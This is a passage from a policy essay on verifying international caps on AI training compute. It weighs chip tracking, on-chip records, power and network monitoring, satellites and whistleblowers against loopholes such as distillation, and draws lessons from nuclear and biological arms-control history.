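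*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW), or one kilowatt per chip. At that rate, the larger run would draw 29 MW, about as much as 24,000 American homes, and the smaller run would draw 0.29 MW, about as much as a large supermarket.

The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare prohibit training runs above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The last column of this table shows how many randomly chosen chips inspectors would have to examine, in a country with a million declared chips, to have a 90 per cent chance of finding one used in such a run.

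| Size of run (FLOP) | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | Chips to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.29 MW | 8,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 2.9 MW | 800 |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 MW | 80 |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 290 MW | 7 |

These figures are approximate. At lower numerical precision the same chips can work about two and a half times as fast, which would cut the number needed for a 10²⁶ run to around 12,000. A developer could also use fewer chips for longer, but inspectors would then have more time to discover the run.

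### Checking declared data centres

Much of the later work builds on a design by Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a language model. The design has four steps:

1. Governments keep a register of who owns which AI chips.
2. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the model in its memory and stores a hash of the copy. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that does not reveal the original, but which no other data will match in practice.
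3. The developer keeps a full record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. The developer must then produce the training record behind each hash.

A developer that refused inspection would draw suspicion, as a company does when it refuses a financial audit. Owners who did not want foreign inspectors in their data centres could send the chips selected for inspection to a neutral site.

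Sampling works because inspectors need to find only one of the chips used in a training run. Shavit estimated the effort needed to detect a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips a year each, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. The world now has about twice as many AI chips, so roughly twice as many inspectors would be needed, which would still be affordable.

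Shavit's design has gaps. It guarantees detection only for runs at least twice the limit, because a hash recorded before a run passes the limit looks like evidence of a legal run. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. Inspectors also cannot yet reliably tell training from other work done on AI chips, such as climate modelling, so Shavit would exempt some chips until researchers solve that problem.

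#### Re-running part of the training

A developer might submit a false training record, so inspectors would repeat parts of the computation and compare the results with the record. Suppose a record has 1,000 segments, 50 of them false. Inspectors who re-ran 60 segments at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false segment, while repeating 6 per cent of the original computation.

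The comparison is harder in practice because the same training code can give slightly different results each time it runs. Inspectors would have to accept close matches, and a developer might be able to fabricate a record that passed. Baker and colleagues think further tests could expose such records, but researchers still have to develop those tests.

Inspectors would also need access to data and models that are among a company's most valuable secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard together. A developer would send its encrypted training records there. The centre's computers would check the records against the hashes taken earlier, run the agreed tests and release only the result.

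#### Measuring chips from outside

Inspectors who did not trust a rival's chips to record their own activity could attach separate instruments, such as power meters, and compare the readings with the declared work. If a data centre with 29,000 chips declares 70 days of work but draws full power for 100 days, 30 days of power use are unexplained, enough for about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

In a country with many chips, even a small measurement error could conceal a large amount of computing. If a million chips ran for 100 days, a 5 per cent error could conceal about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A 1 per cent error could not conceal a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but it could still conceal about 35 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. Baker and colleagues accept that outside measurements suit only agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing.

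Network taps, which record data passing between chips, could provide more detail. Chips that train a large model together exchange data constantly, so inspectors could compare a sample of this traffic with the declared work. Recording all of it would require manufacturers to redesign equipment that sits next to the chips or shares a package with them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes monitoring the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. This would give inspectors raw evidence for other checks, such as re-running the work.

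Inspectors could learn the most from features inside the chips, but these are also the hardest to trust. "Confidential computing", already available on some leading AI chips, lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data and see only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic. But according to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this and related security features. A state with physical control of a chip has far more opportunity to defeat such protections than an ordinary hacker.

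If these methods left inspectors in doubt, the owner could switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the reliable last resort because inspectors can easily confirm that a building has no power. A total halt is therefore easier to verify than a cap.

### Looking for hidden data centres

Governments could follow new chips from the factory to a registered building, because few companies make them. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, working mostly from public information, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch has also identified the buildings that house about 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large sites.

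Koopmanschap and Barten expect around a million chips to remain unaccounted for after further tracing. That is enough for about 35 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, or 3,500 of 10²⁴. To rule out even one hidden run of 10²⁶ by counting chips, a register would have to account for all but 0.14 per cent of the world's stock. Governments that could demand sales records would trace more chips than outside researchers, but this standard would still be very hard to meet.

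#### Satellites and electricity records

A large data centre is easiest to recognise from above by its cooling equipment. At 10 MW it typically has large chillers or rows of cooling towers, which are unusual for a building of its size. At 1 MW it may use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container. One automated classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample of satellite images but missed every smaller one.

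Electricity records become less useful at about the same point. The world has roughly 335 to 1,325 data centres that draw more than 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 MW. Inspectors could plausibly visit every site above 10 MW. But a hidden cluster drawing 0.1 MW could look like any of millions of medium-sized commercial customers in those records.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP at a single site is therefore large enough to find if its owner does not try to hide it, while a run of 10²⁴ is not. If the owner does try to hide it, even the larger run may go undetected. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Their 10 MW figure comes from a single study using public data, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

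Once inspectors had identified a suspicious site, they could ask to enter it. The IAEA already checks the design of nuclear plants for hidden rooms and installs cameras that reveal whether anyone has tampered with them. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through the agency's methods one by one for ideas that could apply to AI. But a right to visit suspicious sites is little help in finding a small cluster that nobody suspects.

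#### People who know

People working on a hidden project can reveal it, whatever its size. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts leave out many construction and maintenance workers. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, inspectors would have a 94 per cent chance of hearing about it. With 20 people, the chance would be 18 per cent.

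The chances would not be independent, since a government could choose loyal staff and watch them all. An agreement could give employees regular private meetings with inspectors, offer rewards and protect anonymous reports. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies in their answers. These methods will weaken if AI systems take over more of the research, because fewer people will need to know about a secret run.

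Intelligence agencies could intercept communications, break into computers or recruit informants without the other country's consent. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. But a government may be unwilling to share such evidence, so an accusation based on it may not persuade third countries.

### How ready are the tools?

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers: features built into AI chips, network taps, power meters and other sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They treat satellite images and site inspections as supplements. Each layer is meant to cover both declared and hidden data centres, so that the system would still work if one layer failed. Three independent layers that each caught half of all violations would together catch 87.5 per cent. But layers can fail together,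 since a government that chose only loyal staff would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and the recruitment of informants.

| Tool | State of development | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and tracking | Proposed; researchers have partial data | Feasible for new chips with today's supply chain |
| Records kept by chips | Some security features on sale; secure versions proposed | Several years for new features |
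| Re-running training in a neutral data centre | Small research trials of re-running; the data centre is only proposed | A few years of serious effort |
| Network taps and power sensors | Proposed for this use, from familiar technology | Perhaps several months to build and install; analysis unsolved |
| On-site inspection and cameras | In use for nuclear agreements | Short, once parties grant access |
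| Whistleblowers and interviews | In use in other fields | Little preparation |
| Satellites and intelligence | In use | Available now |

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but that states could after five years of serious effort. They think new devices outside the chips could take as little as several months, while new features inside the chips would take several years to design and spread.

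Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the outside devices. They expect that a determined state could get round them until researchers make substantial progress. A network tap may be quick to build, but inspectors would also need to know what its records prove. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), published nine months after Harack and colleagues' report, reaches a similar conclusion. It lists on-chip metering, proof that training followed the rules and privacy-preserving checks among the technologies that do not yet exist at "governance grade".

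Spending has been small for a task of this size. Baker and colleagues cite $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of devices and an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for a wider set. If four million H100s had insecure features, replacing them would cost about $120 billion, which is a strong argument for devices that owners can attach to existing chips.

An agreement signed soon would therefore depend mainly on people, satellites, intelligence and access to known sites. These might provide reasonable assurance about a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, but much less about a cap of 10²⁴, the level in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so a run with 290 chips would fall outside it. Under a low cap, inspectors could still sample declared chips and track new ones, but they would have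 little chance of finding a small hidden cluster from its buildings or power use.

### What a compute cap misses

Perfect inspections would show only that nobody had exceeded a certain number of operations. They would not show that capabilities had stopped growing.

#### Better algorithms

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated, using results from 2012 to 2023, that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year.

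This table shows how many chips a developer would need for 100 days to match a run that takes 29,000 chips today, assuming progress continues at the same pace and chips do not improve.

| Compute requirement halves every | Chips needed after two years | Chips needed after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 8,800 | 2,700 |
| 8 months | 3,600 | 450 |
| 5 months | 1,000 | 40 |

After 8 to 21 months, the number falls below 10,000, where satellites stop being reliable. A cap that inspectors can verify today may therefore need to be lowered within two years to prevent the same capabilities, which would make it harder to verify. Faster chips would shorten this period.

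Progress might be slower under an agreement, because researchers test new methods by training models and a cap would restrict the largest tests. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that most of the past gains they could explain came from changes that help large models much more than small ones. If that remains true, developers limited to small training runs would improve more slowly than the table suggests. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, so neither estimate directly describes dangerous abilities.

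#### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer reproduce some of a larger model's abilities in a small one with much less compute. The small model's training run may be well under the cap, since its total excludes the operations that trained the larger model. Inspectors who counted only FLOP would find nothing wrong. To detect distillation, they would have to examine the training data or compare the two models' answers, so the parties would need a rule on data as well as compute.

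#### Training spread over many sites

If 100 sites with 290 chips each could train one model together, a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would look from outside like 100 small clusters. This used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange so much data, but newer methods need less. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that distributed training will lose little efficiency, so they look for verification methods that also work in small data centres. Satellites would be of little use against a project spread over 100 sites, but chip tracking would still work, and the project might need more staff, who could report it.

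#### Computation after training

Developers increasingly improve models after pre-training, often through reinforcement learning. The model first attempts a task, which is inference, and is then adjusted to reward successful attempts, which is training. If an agreement counted only the compute used for the adjustments, a developer could use a large amount on the attempts without approaching the cap.

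A finished model may also perform better when given more computation for each answer, even long after inspectors have approved the training run. Barnett and Scher list the implications of this trend as an open question for AI governance. Inspectors could meter inference in declared data centres, but they would then be monitoring ordinary commercial services as well as research.

Because of these trends, Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could stop developers from reaching a given capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences against the systems that smaller developers will be able to build later. The parties could gain more time by limiting chip production or large algorithmic experiments, but inspectors would then have to monitor factories and research as well as training runs.

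## How do verification and trust change what each side can offer?

Inspections that miss some violations can still make an agreement possible. They reduce the harm a country suffers if its rival cheats, and they give the rival less reason to cheat. A country that would otherwise demand large concessions in return for restraint may then accept a limit, or even offer something to get one.

### How much trust does a limit require?

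Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to a country, keeping a limit while its rival cheats is worth −20, and no agreement is worth 0. If the country thinks its rival will comply with probability p, the agreement is worth 10p − 20(1 − p). This is positive only if p is above 2/3, so the country should refuse unless it thinks its rival's chance of complying is higher than that.

Now suppose inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of catching a cheat early enough for the country to respond, which cuts its loss from 20 to 2. Its average loss from being cheated is then 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6, so it can join if it is at least about 36 per cent sure that its rival will comply (5.6/15.6).

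The rival gains 10 if it complies and 25 if it cheats without being caught, but loses 5 if inspectors catch it.

| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Average loss from being cheated | Confidence needed to join | What the rival expects from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 67% | 25 |
| 50% | 11 | 52% | 10 |
| 80% | 5.6 | 36% | 1 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 22% | −3.5 |

With these payoffs, a rival does better by complying than by cheating once the chance of detection exceeds 50 per cent. At 80 per cent, it would comply out of self-interest, whatever its type. The country still has to judge how much its rival wants to win, because cheating would be worthwhile even at 80 per cent if success were worth more than 70. A government that expected frontier AI to bring it lasting dominance might well value success that highly.

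Inspections also change the terms on offer. If the country is 50 per cent sure that its rival will comply, an agreement without inspections is worth −5 to it, and it would want at least 5 in compensation, perhaps in chips or access to markets. If inspections have an 80 per cent chance of detecting cheating, the same agreement is worth 2.2, and the country could make a small concession and still benefit.

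### Catching a cheat in time

Detection counts in this calculation only if it comes within the breakout time, which is how long a cheat needs to gain a decisive benefit. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader that pauses while a follower may secretly carry on. After a breach, the leader stays paused until it has detected the breach and put its response into effect, or until the agreed pause ends, whichever comes first. The leader keeps its lead only if this period is shorter than the time the follower needs to catch up.

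Suppose the follower breaks a pause on training and needs seven months to catch up. If the leader takes four months to discover the breach and two to restart its own training, it is still ahead when it restarts. But both sides may keep acquiring chips while they comply with the pause, and a follower with more chips can close the same gap faster. If its catch-up time fell to five months, the leader would restart a month too late. A long agreement would therefore need a detection and response standard that tightened over time, an earlier restart date or further safeguards.

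Responding to a broken limit can take much longer than detecting it. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 under an informal moratorium with no inspections. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the talks on a comprehensive test ban treaty, describes how the moratorium ended. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 with a series it had obviously prepared in advance. American laboratories had not even been allowed to buy cable, because that might have looked like preparation for testing. The United States managed a small underground test within two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until late April 1962, almost eight months after the first Soviet explosion.

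When the US Joint Chiefs of Staff endorsed a partial test ban in 1963, one of their conditions was that the United States stay ready to resume atmospheric testing promptly. A country that limited its AI training could similarly keep staff, chips and a prepared training run in reserve. This would let it respond faster to a violation, but it would also shorten the time it needed to break the limits itself and might alarm its rival.

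Governments may also choose not to respond to violations. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that Washington is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon" them because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If so, more inspectors would do little to deter cheating, since the loss of 5 in the example occurs only if somebody imposes it. American officials already distinguished detection from response in 1989, when they assessed how to verify START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. They considered separately how to collect evidence, how much a violation would matter and whether countermeasures would come in time.

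### What accepting or refusing inspection conveys

A country that agrees to inspection sends a costly signal, because inspection is worse for a cheat than for an honest country. Suppose that inspectors would learn secrets worth 3 to either kind of country. An honest country still gets 7 from the agreement. A country with a hidden project expects only 1 from cheating under inspection, and losing its secrets reduces that to −2. It would do better to refuse, so accepting inspection is good evidence that a country has nothing to hide.

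Refusal is weaker evidence of cheating, because an honest country whose secrets are worth 12 would refuse too. Suppose a negotiator thinks there is an even chance the other country is honest, and that 40 per cent of honest countries have secrets this valuable. If every cheat refuses, a refusal lowers the estimated chance of honesty from 50 to 29 per cent. That would justify caution, but a negotiator who concluded that the country was cheating could easily be wrong.

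AI developers have trade secrets to protect. Barnett and Scher point out that some AI chips may also be in sensitive military facilities, where few governments would welcome foreign inspectors.

Iraq's experience shows that obstructing inspectors can be dangerous even for a state that isn't hiding weapons. After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons under international inspection. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, an agency that both concealed the weapons programmes and protected Saddam. The United States was trying to organise his overthrow, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign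 of hidden weapons, and it contributed to the 2003 invasion.

### Why is arms control so rare?

Coe and Vaynman (2019) use Iraq as one of the cases supporting a general theory in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They argue that states seldom limit their weapons because inspectors with enough access to prove compliance would also learn things that would help in a war. Fear of secret cheating cannot explain the rarity, they argue, since a state could always prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere.

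In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. In each round, the monitoring state either takes a costly action, such as war or an arms build-up, or offers a settlement. The other state chooses whether to admit monitors and whether to try to arm in secret. An attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and success is immediately obvious. If the attempt fails, the monitoring state detects it with probability τ. An agreement can deter the attempt only if:

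δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is what the two states together save by avoiding conflict, which is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is the gain from becoming armed, compared with being caught and punished. The discount factor δ is how much the next round matters relative to this one. The left side is the reward a state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

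For example, if S is 20, G is 100, k is 1, λ is 10 per cent and δ is 0.9, the monitoring state needs at least a 38 per cent chance of detecting a failed attempt. If G, the value of becoming armed, were 200 instead, the monitoring state would need at least a 94 per cent chance.

Satellites and spies can sometimes achieve the detection rate a state needs without the other state's cooperation. If they can't, the other state has to open itself to monitoring, which it can safely do only up to a point. Beyond that point, the monitoring state would learn so much that it would rather attack or arm itself than keep the agreement. If the limit corresponds to a detection rate of 60 per cent, a deal is possible when the monitoring state needs 38 per cent but not when it needs 94 per cent.

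In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, even if that state could arm very quickly and gain a decisive advantage. Both states would see any cheating at once, so neither would be worse off than without an agreement, and they would save the cost of an arms race. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both sides can arm.

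This suggests that a limit on AI training may be possible even when the reward for cheating is large. But the reasoning assumes that a state keeping the agreement can still respond as fast as it could without one, and a country that had stopped its own training might not be able to.

#### The historical evidence

The naval limits agreed at Washington in 1922 had no inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. The same powers failed to limit armies and air forces, because conscription could expand an army rapidly and factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked such limits, as they had in Germany after the First World War. Britain objected because inspectors would have discovered how short of military supplies it was, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend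 it.

According to Coe and Vaynman, the Cold War superpowers mostly limited weapons they could monitor themselves. Talks on freezing nuclear forces failed in 1964, but after satellites had improved, similar talks led to the SALT I agreements of 1972.

The arms races in the three sets of cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but that figure does not show how much of the spending better inspections would have prevented. Other scholars consider domestic politics the main obstacle to agreements. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks can block agreements only because the inspections both sides would accept are usually too weak to satisfy the hawks.

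Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, objects that analysts should ask why governments would negotiate before asking how to enforce an agreement. This is a fair point about AI, since neither Washington nor Beijing has proposed a training cap that inspectors could check.

### The test-ban talks: three inspections or seven?

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. They could detect explosions in the atmosphere from sound waves and radioactive debris. Underground explosions were harder to identify because they can look like earthquakes on a seismograph. That summer, experts from both sides agreed on a network of about 170 monitoring posts. They expected it to identify 90 per cent of events as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, leaving 20 to 100 a year that could be identified only by visiting the site.

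The agreement among the experts did not last. In January 1959 American negotiators reported that new tests had shown that earthquakes and explosions were much harder to tell apart than the experts had thought. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. American scientists also calculated that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity might make its signal 300 times weaker. Soviet negotiators were outraged and asked why a country that wanted a ban would spend money on ways to evade it.

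These technical doubts led the two sides to argue over how many inspections to allow. The Americans asked for about 20 a year in February 1960. The Soviet Union offered three that August and withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West wanted to send in "NATO spies", according to a chronology in Time. They also disagreed about who would choose the sites. Western negotiators wanted technical criteria to trigger inspections automatically, while the Soviet Union preferred a political decision on each case.

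The Cuban missile crisis made Kennedy and Khrushchev keener to agree on a nuclear test ban. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts that Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition to inspections in a letter of 19 December 1962, but he would allow only two or three a year. Kennedy lowered his demand to between eight and ten, and then to seven. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, part of the official American record, notes that Khrushchev thought more than three would amount to spying, and that Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many they needed.

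By 1962 American researchers expected 10 to 15 unidentified seismic events a year in the Soviet Union above the size they wanted to police. The calculation in the following table assumes 12 such earthquakes a year, random inspections, and inspectors who always recognise the site of an explosion.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching one secret test | Chance of catching at least one of four |
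|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23% | 61% |
| 7 | 54% | 93% |
| 10 | 77% | 99% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% |

With the payoffs used earlier, deterring a cheat requires a chance of detection above 50 per cent. Seven inspections would have deterred even a single secret test, while three would have deterred only a series. The right number of inspections therefore depended on how many secret tests would have been militarily useful and how many earthquakes seismologists could rule out as tests. If they had reduced the unexplained earthquakes to two a year, three inspections would have covered every suspicious event.

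Seismologists soon came close to this. They found that an underground explosion produces much weaker surface waves than an earthquake whose deep waves are equally strong. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963, without the planned network. The number of Soviet and Chinese earthquakes that resembled five-kiloton explosions turned out to be about zero, so research soon removed the margin of error that the negotiators had been arguing over.

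In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on banning underground nuclear tests and, within ten days, agreed to ban all others. This removed the need for on-site inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, and the treaty did not mention verification. ADST (2016), an archive of American diplomats' recollections, adds that the Western governments had feared that accepting a ban without rigorous controls would set a bad precedent. A partial ban avoided this because each side could monitor it with its own instruments.

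The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but hardly slowed the development of nuclear weapons. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. An AI agreement that covered only the data centres visible to satellites could have a similar result, because developers could turn to smaller sites and more efficient methods.

Richards and Zavales doubt that two-thirds of the Senate would have approved a full ban on nuclear testing, even if Kennedy and Khrushchev had agreed on the number of inspections.

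### Inspectors at the factory gate, and a treaty with none

In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted far more inspection than it had refused in 1963. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of these were on mobile launchers that satellites could easily miss. The treaty at first allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year, the number the Americans had asked for in 1960. Each side could also station inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991.

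The negotiators reached agreement by asking for less access. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", until American officials realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The later plan gave inspectors access to only one production site, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet political leaders concluded that inspections would embarrass their armed forces more than weaken them. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that the Soviet Union could have hidden some violations under this plan, but it made cheating on a useful scale risky enough to deter. The inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied.

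The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

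The United States had been willing to sign without inspections partly because it thought it had little to lose if others cheated. It had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, regardless of what other countries did. In the first example's terms, it put its loss from being cheated well below 20. No leading AI power could claim that a rival's cheating on a training limit would do it so little harm.

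Biological weapons are unusually hard to inspect because a laboratory can be small and much of its equipment has ordinary medical uses. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection scheme for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect commercial and defence research secrets. Frontier AI falls between missiles and biological weapons in how easily it can be inspected. A cluster of 29,000 chips is about as conspicuous as a missile factory, but a cluster of 290 is easier to disguise.

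States may leave a right to inspect unused because demanding an inspection amounts to an accusation. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of a suspicious site, but Baker and colleagues report that no member has ever done so. The INF Treaty's yearly quotas made inspections routine, and a quota could do the same for AI data centres.

### Can AI inspectors check without seeing secrets?

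Coe and Vaynman's theory favours solutions like the factory sensor, which revealed compliance and little else. Cryptographers hope to achieve the same for AI with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without disclosing the information behind it. A developer could in principle prove that a training run had stayed below a cap while keeping its data and methods secret. According to Baker and colleagues, however, existing proofs do not hide a model's architecture (its basic design), which companies often guard closely.

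Physicists have worked on a similar problem with nuclear weapons. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) explains that they have devised ways to confirm that a warhead is genuine without revealing how it works, but that these methods often need special hardware and rely on a few one-off measurements. A single measurement would prove much less about an AI training run, because the run lasts for months.

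A simpler idea from the same field is to reveal a declaration in stages. A country could list all its data centres and give its rival only a hash (a digital fingerprint) of each entry. When the rival chose an entry to inspect, the country would have to disclose it, and the rival could use the hash to check whether the entry had been changed. The country would reveal its sites one at a time, and only as inspections required.

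Governments could also make inspection less intrusive by planning for it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from military installations and from other kinds of data centre. It also suggests that an AI system could examine confidential records and report only whether they show compliance. Both sides would have to trust that system, a difficulty Coe and Vaynman also see with human third parties. A country might suspect the monitor of bias or, as in Iraq, of working for its rival.

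Privacy-preserving checks help only at sites that inspectors already know about. Someone may have to enter a military base to rule out a secret data centre there, and no cryptographic proof can replace that visit. The checks could therefore do much to meet companies' objections but much less to meet those of armed forces.

According to research by Vaynman and Volpe that *The Manhattan Trap* applies to AI, two properties of a technology make it harder to verify an agreement without exposing secrets. If military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need more access. If the technology is widely used throughout the armed forces and the economy, that access reveals more. AI has both properties, so the paper considers arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed. It gives a limit on superintelligence alone a better chance. Inspectors could ignore most uses of AI, and if cheating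 brought little benefit, as the paper argues, a lower detection rate would be enough to deter it.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises another problem, which is that nuclear inspectors measure physical things against objective standards, while nobody can yet measure whether an AI system will cause harm. The problem is smaller for a compute cap than for a capability limit, because chips and electricity are physical things that inspectors can measure.

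### Should trust or verification come first?

Some officials think that adversaries need some trust before they can agree on inspections. The US government's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review supported verifiable arms control but said that progress required reliable partners and a foundation of trust. For AI, Patell and Guest give the fullest account of how diplomacy could build such trust, though they see it as a complement to costlier signals. They recommend sustained official talks and "Track II" meetings, in which scholars and former officials speak unofficially. Talks could also draw attention to shared benefits, such as AI research on diseases. Regular contact would give each side fresh evidence of the other's intentions and a channel for negotiating more substantial agreements.

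The opposing view is that verification makes trust largely unnecessary and can create it over time. Coe and Vaynman write that with enough monitoring, it does not matter whether either side has hostile aims. As first steps for AI, *Agreements Have a Clock* suggests declaring the data centres that an agreement would cover, keeping training records that outsiders can audit, and agreeing on inspection procedures. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects low-tech methods to be critical if governments need verification soon.

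Small steps can build trust only if each side can see whether the other has kept to them. Suppose a country thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival is restrained. A restrained rival would always keep a small, monitored promise, and an opportunist would keep it half the time. If the rival keeps the promise, the country's estimate rises to 67 per cent, and after a second kept promise it reaches 80 per cent. Without monitoring, both types would appear to comply and the estimate would stay at 50 per cent. A patient opportunist might also keep every small promise and wait for a bigger prize, so a good record cannot replace inspection when the stakes rise.

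The historical cases mostly favour verification. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which relied on trust, while the partial test ban and SALT I show that hostile governments can agree to limits they can check for themselves. Supporters of trust can point to the INF Treaty, since the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections only after Gorbachev had begun to improve relations. Iraq also supports part of their argument, because inspections cannot work if the inspected government expects them to be used for its overthrow. Each side therefore needs some confidence in how the other will use what it learns.

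That kind of confidence is easier to build at sites that contain few secrets. The United States and China could exchange lists of large commercial data centres, most of which are already visible by satellite, and invite each other to visit one. Their engineers could test power meters and checks of records on a cluster built for the purpose. The existing AI dialogue would be a natural place to settle the procedures, and a failed trial would do little harm.

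Research on verification can start without trust or a treaty. Before 1960 the US government spent about $0.7 million a year on basic seismology. An official panel recommended about $18 million, and the government provided it. Most of the resulting improvements came too late for the 1963 test-ban talks, which is a reason to fund the equivalent work on AI before negotiators need it.

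## What would hold the parties to a limit, and how could they leave it?

Inspectors can report that a country has broken a training limit, but they cannot punish it. No court can compel the United States or China to comply, so the other parties would have to impose penalties themselves. They would have to act quickly, because a penalty that hurts a country today may have little effect once its AI has given it a large lead.

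### Reputation, retaliation and chip supply

In Finke's pessimistic case, the signatories to a limit cannot shut down each other's data centres. The great powers would then face only minor material penalties for breaking it, and their main reason to comply would be reputation. A government that broke the limit would find it harder to make other agreements, but this matters only if it still needs other governments. Finke notes that reputation would keep its value if countries with advanced AI still gained from trade with countries without it, which is uncertain. Patell and Guest think even a dominant country would lose something by ruling as a tyrant when it could have prospered peacefully, but they doubt that this loss would restrain it.

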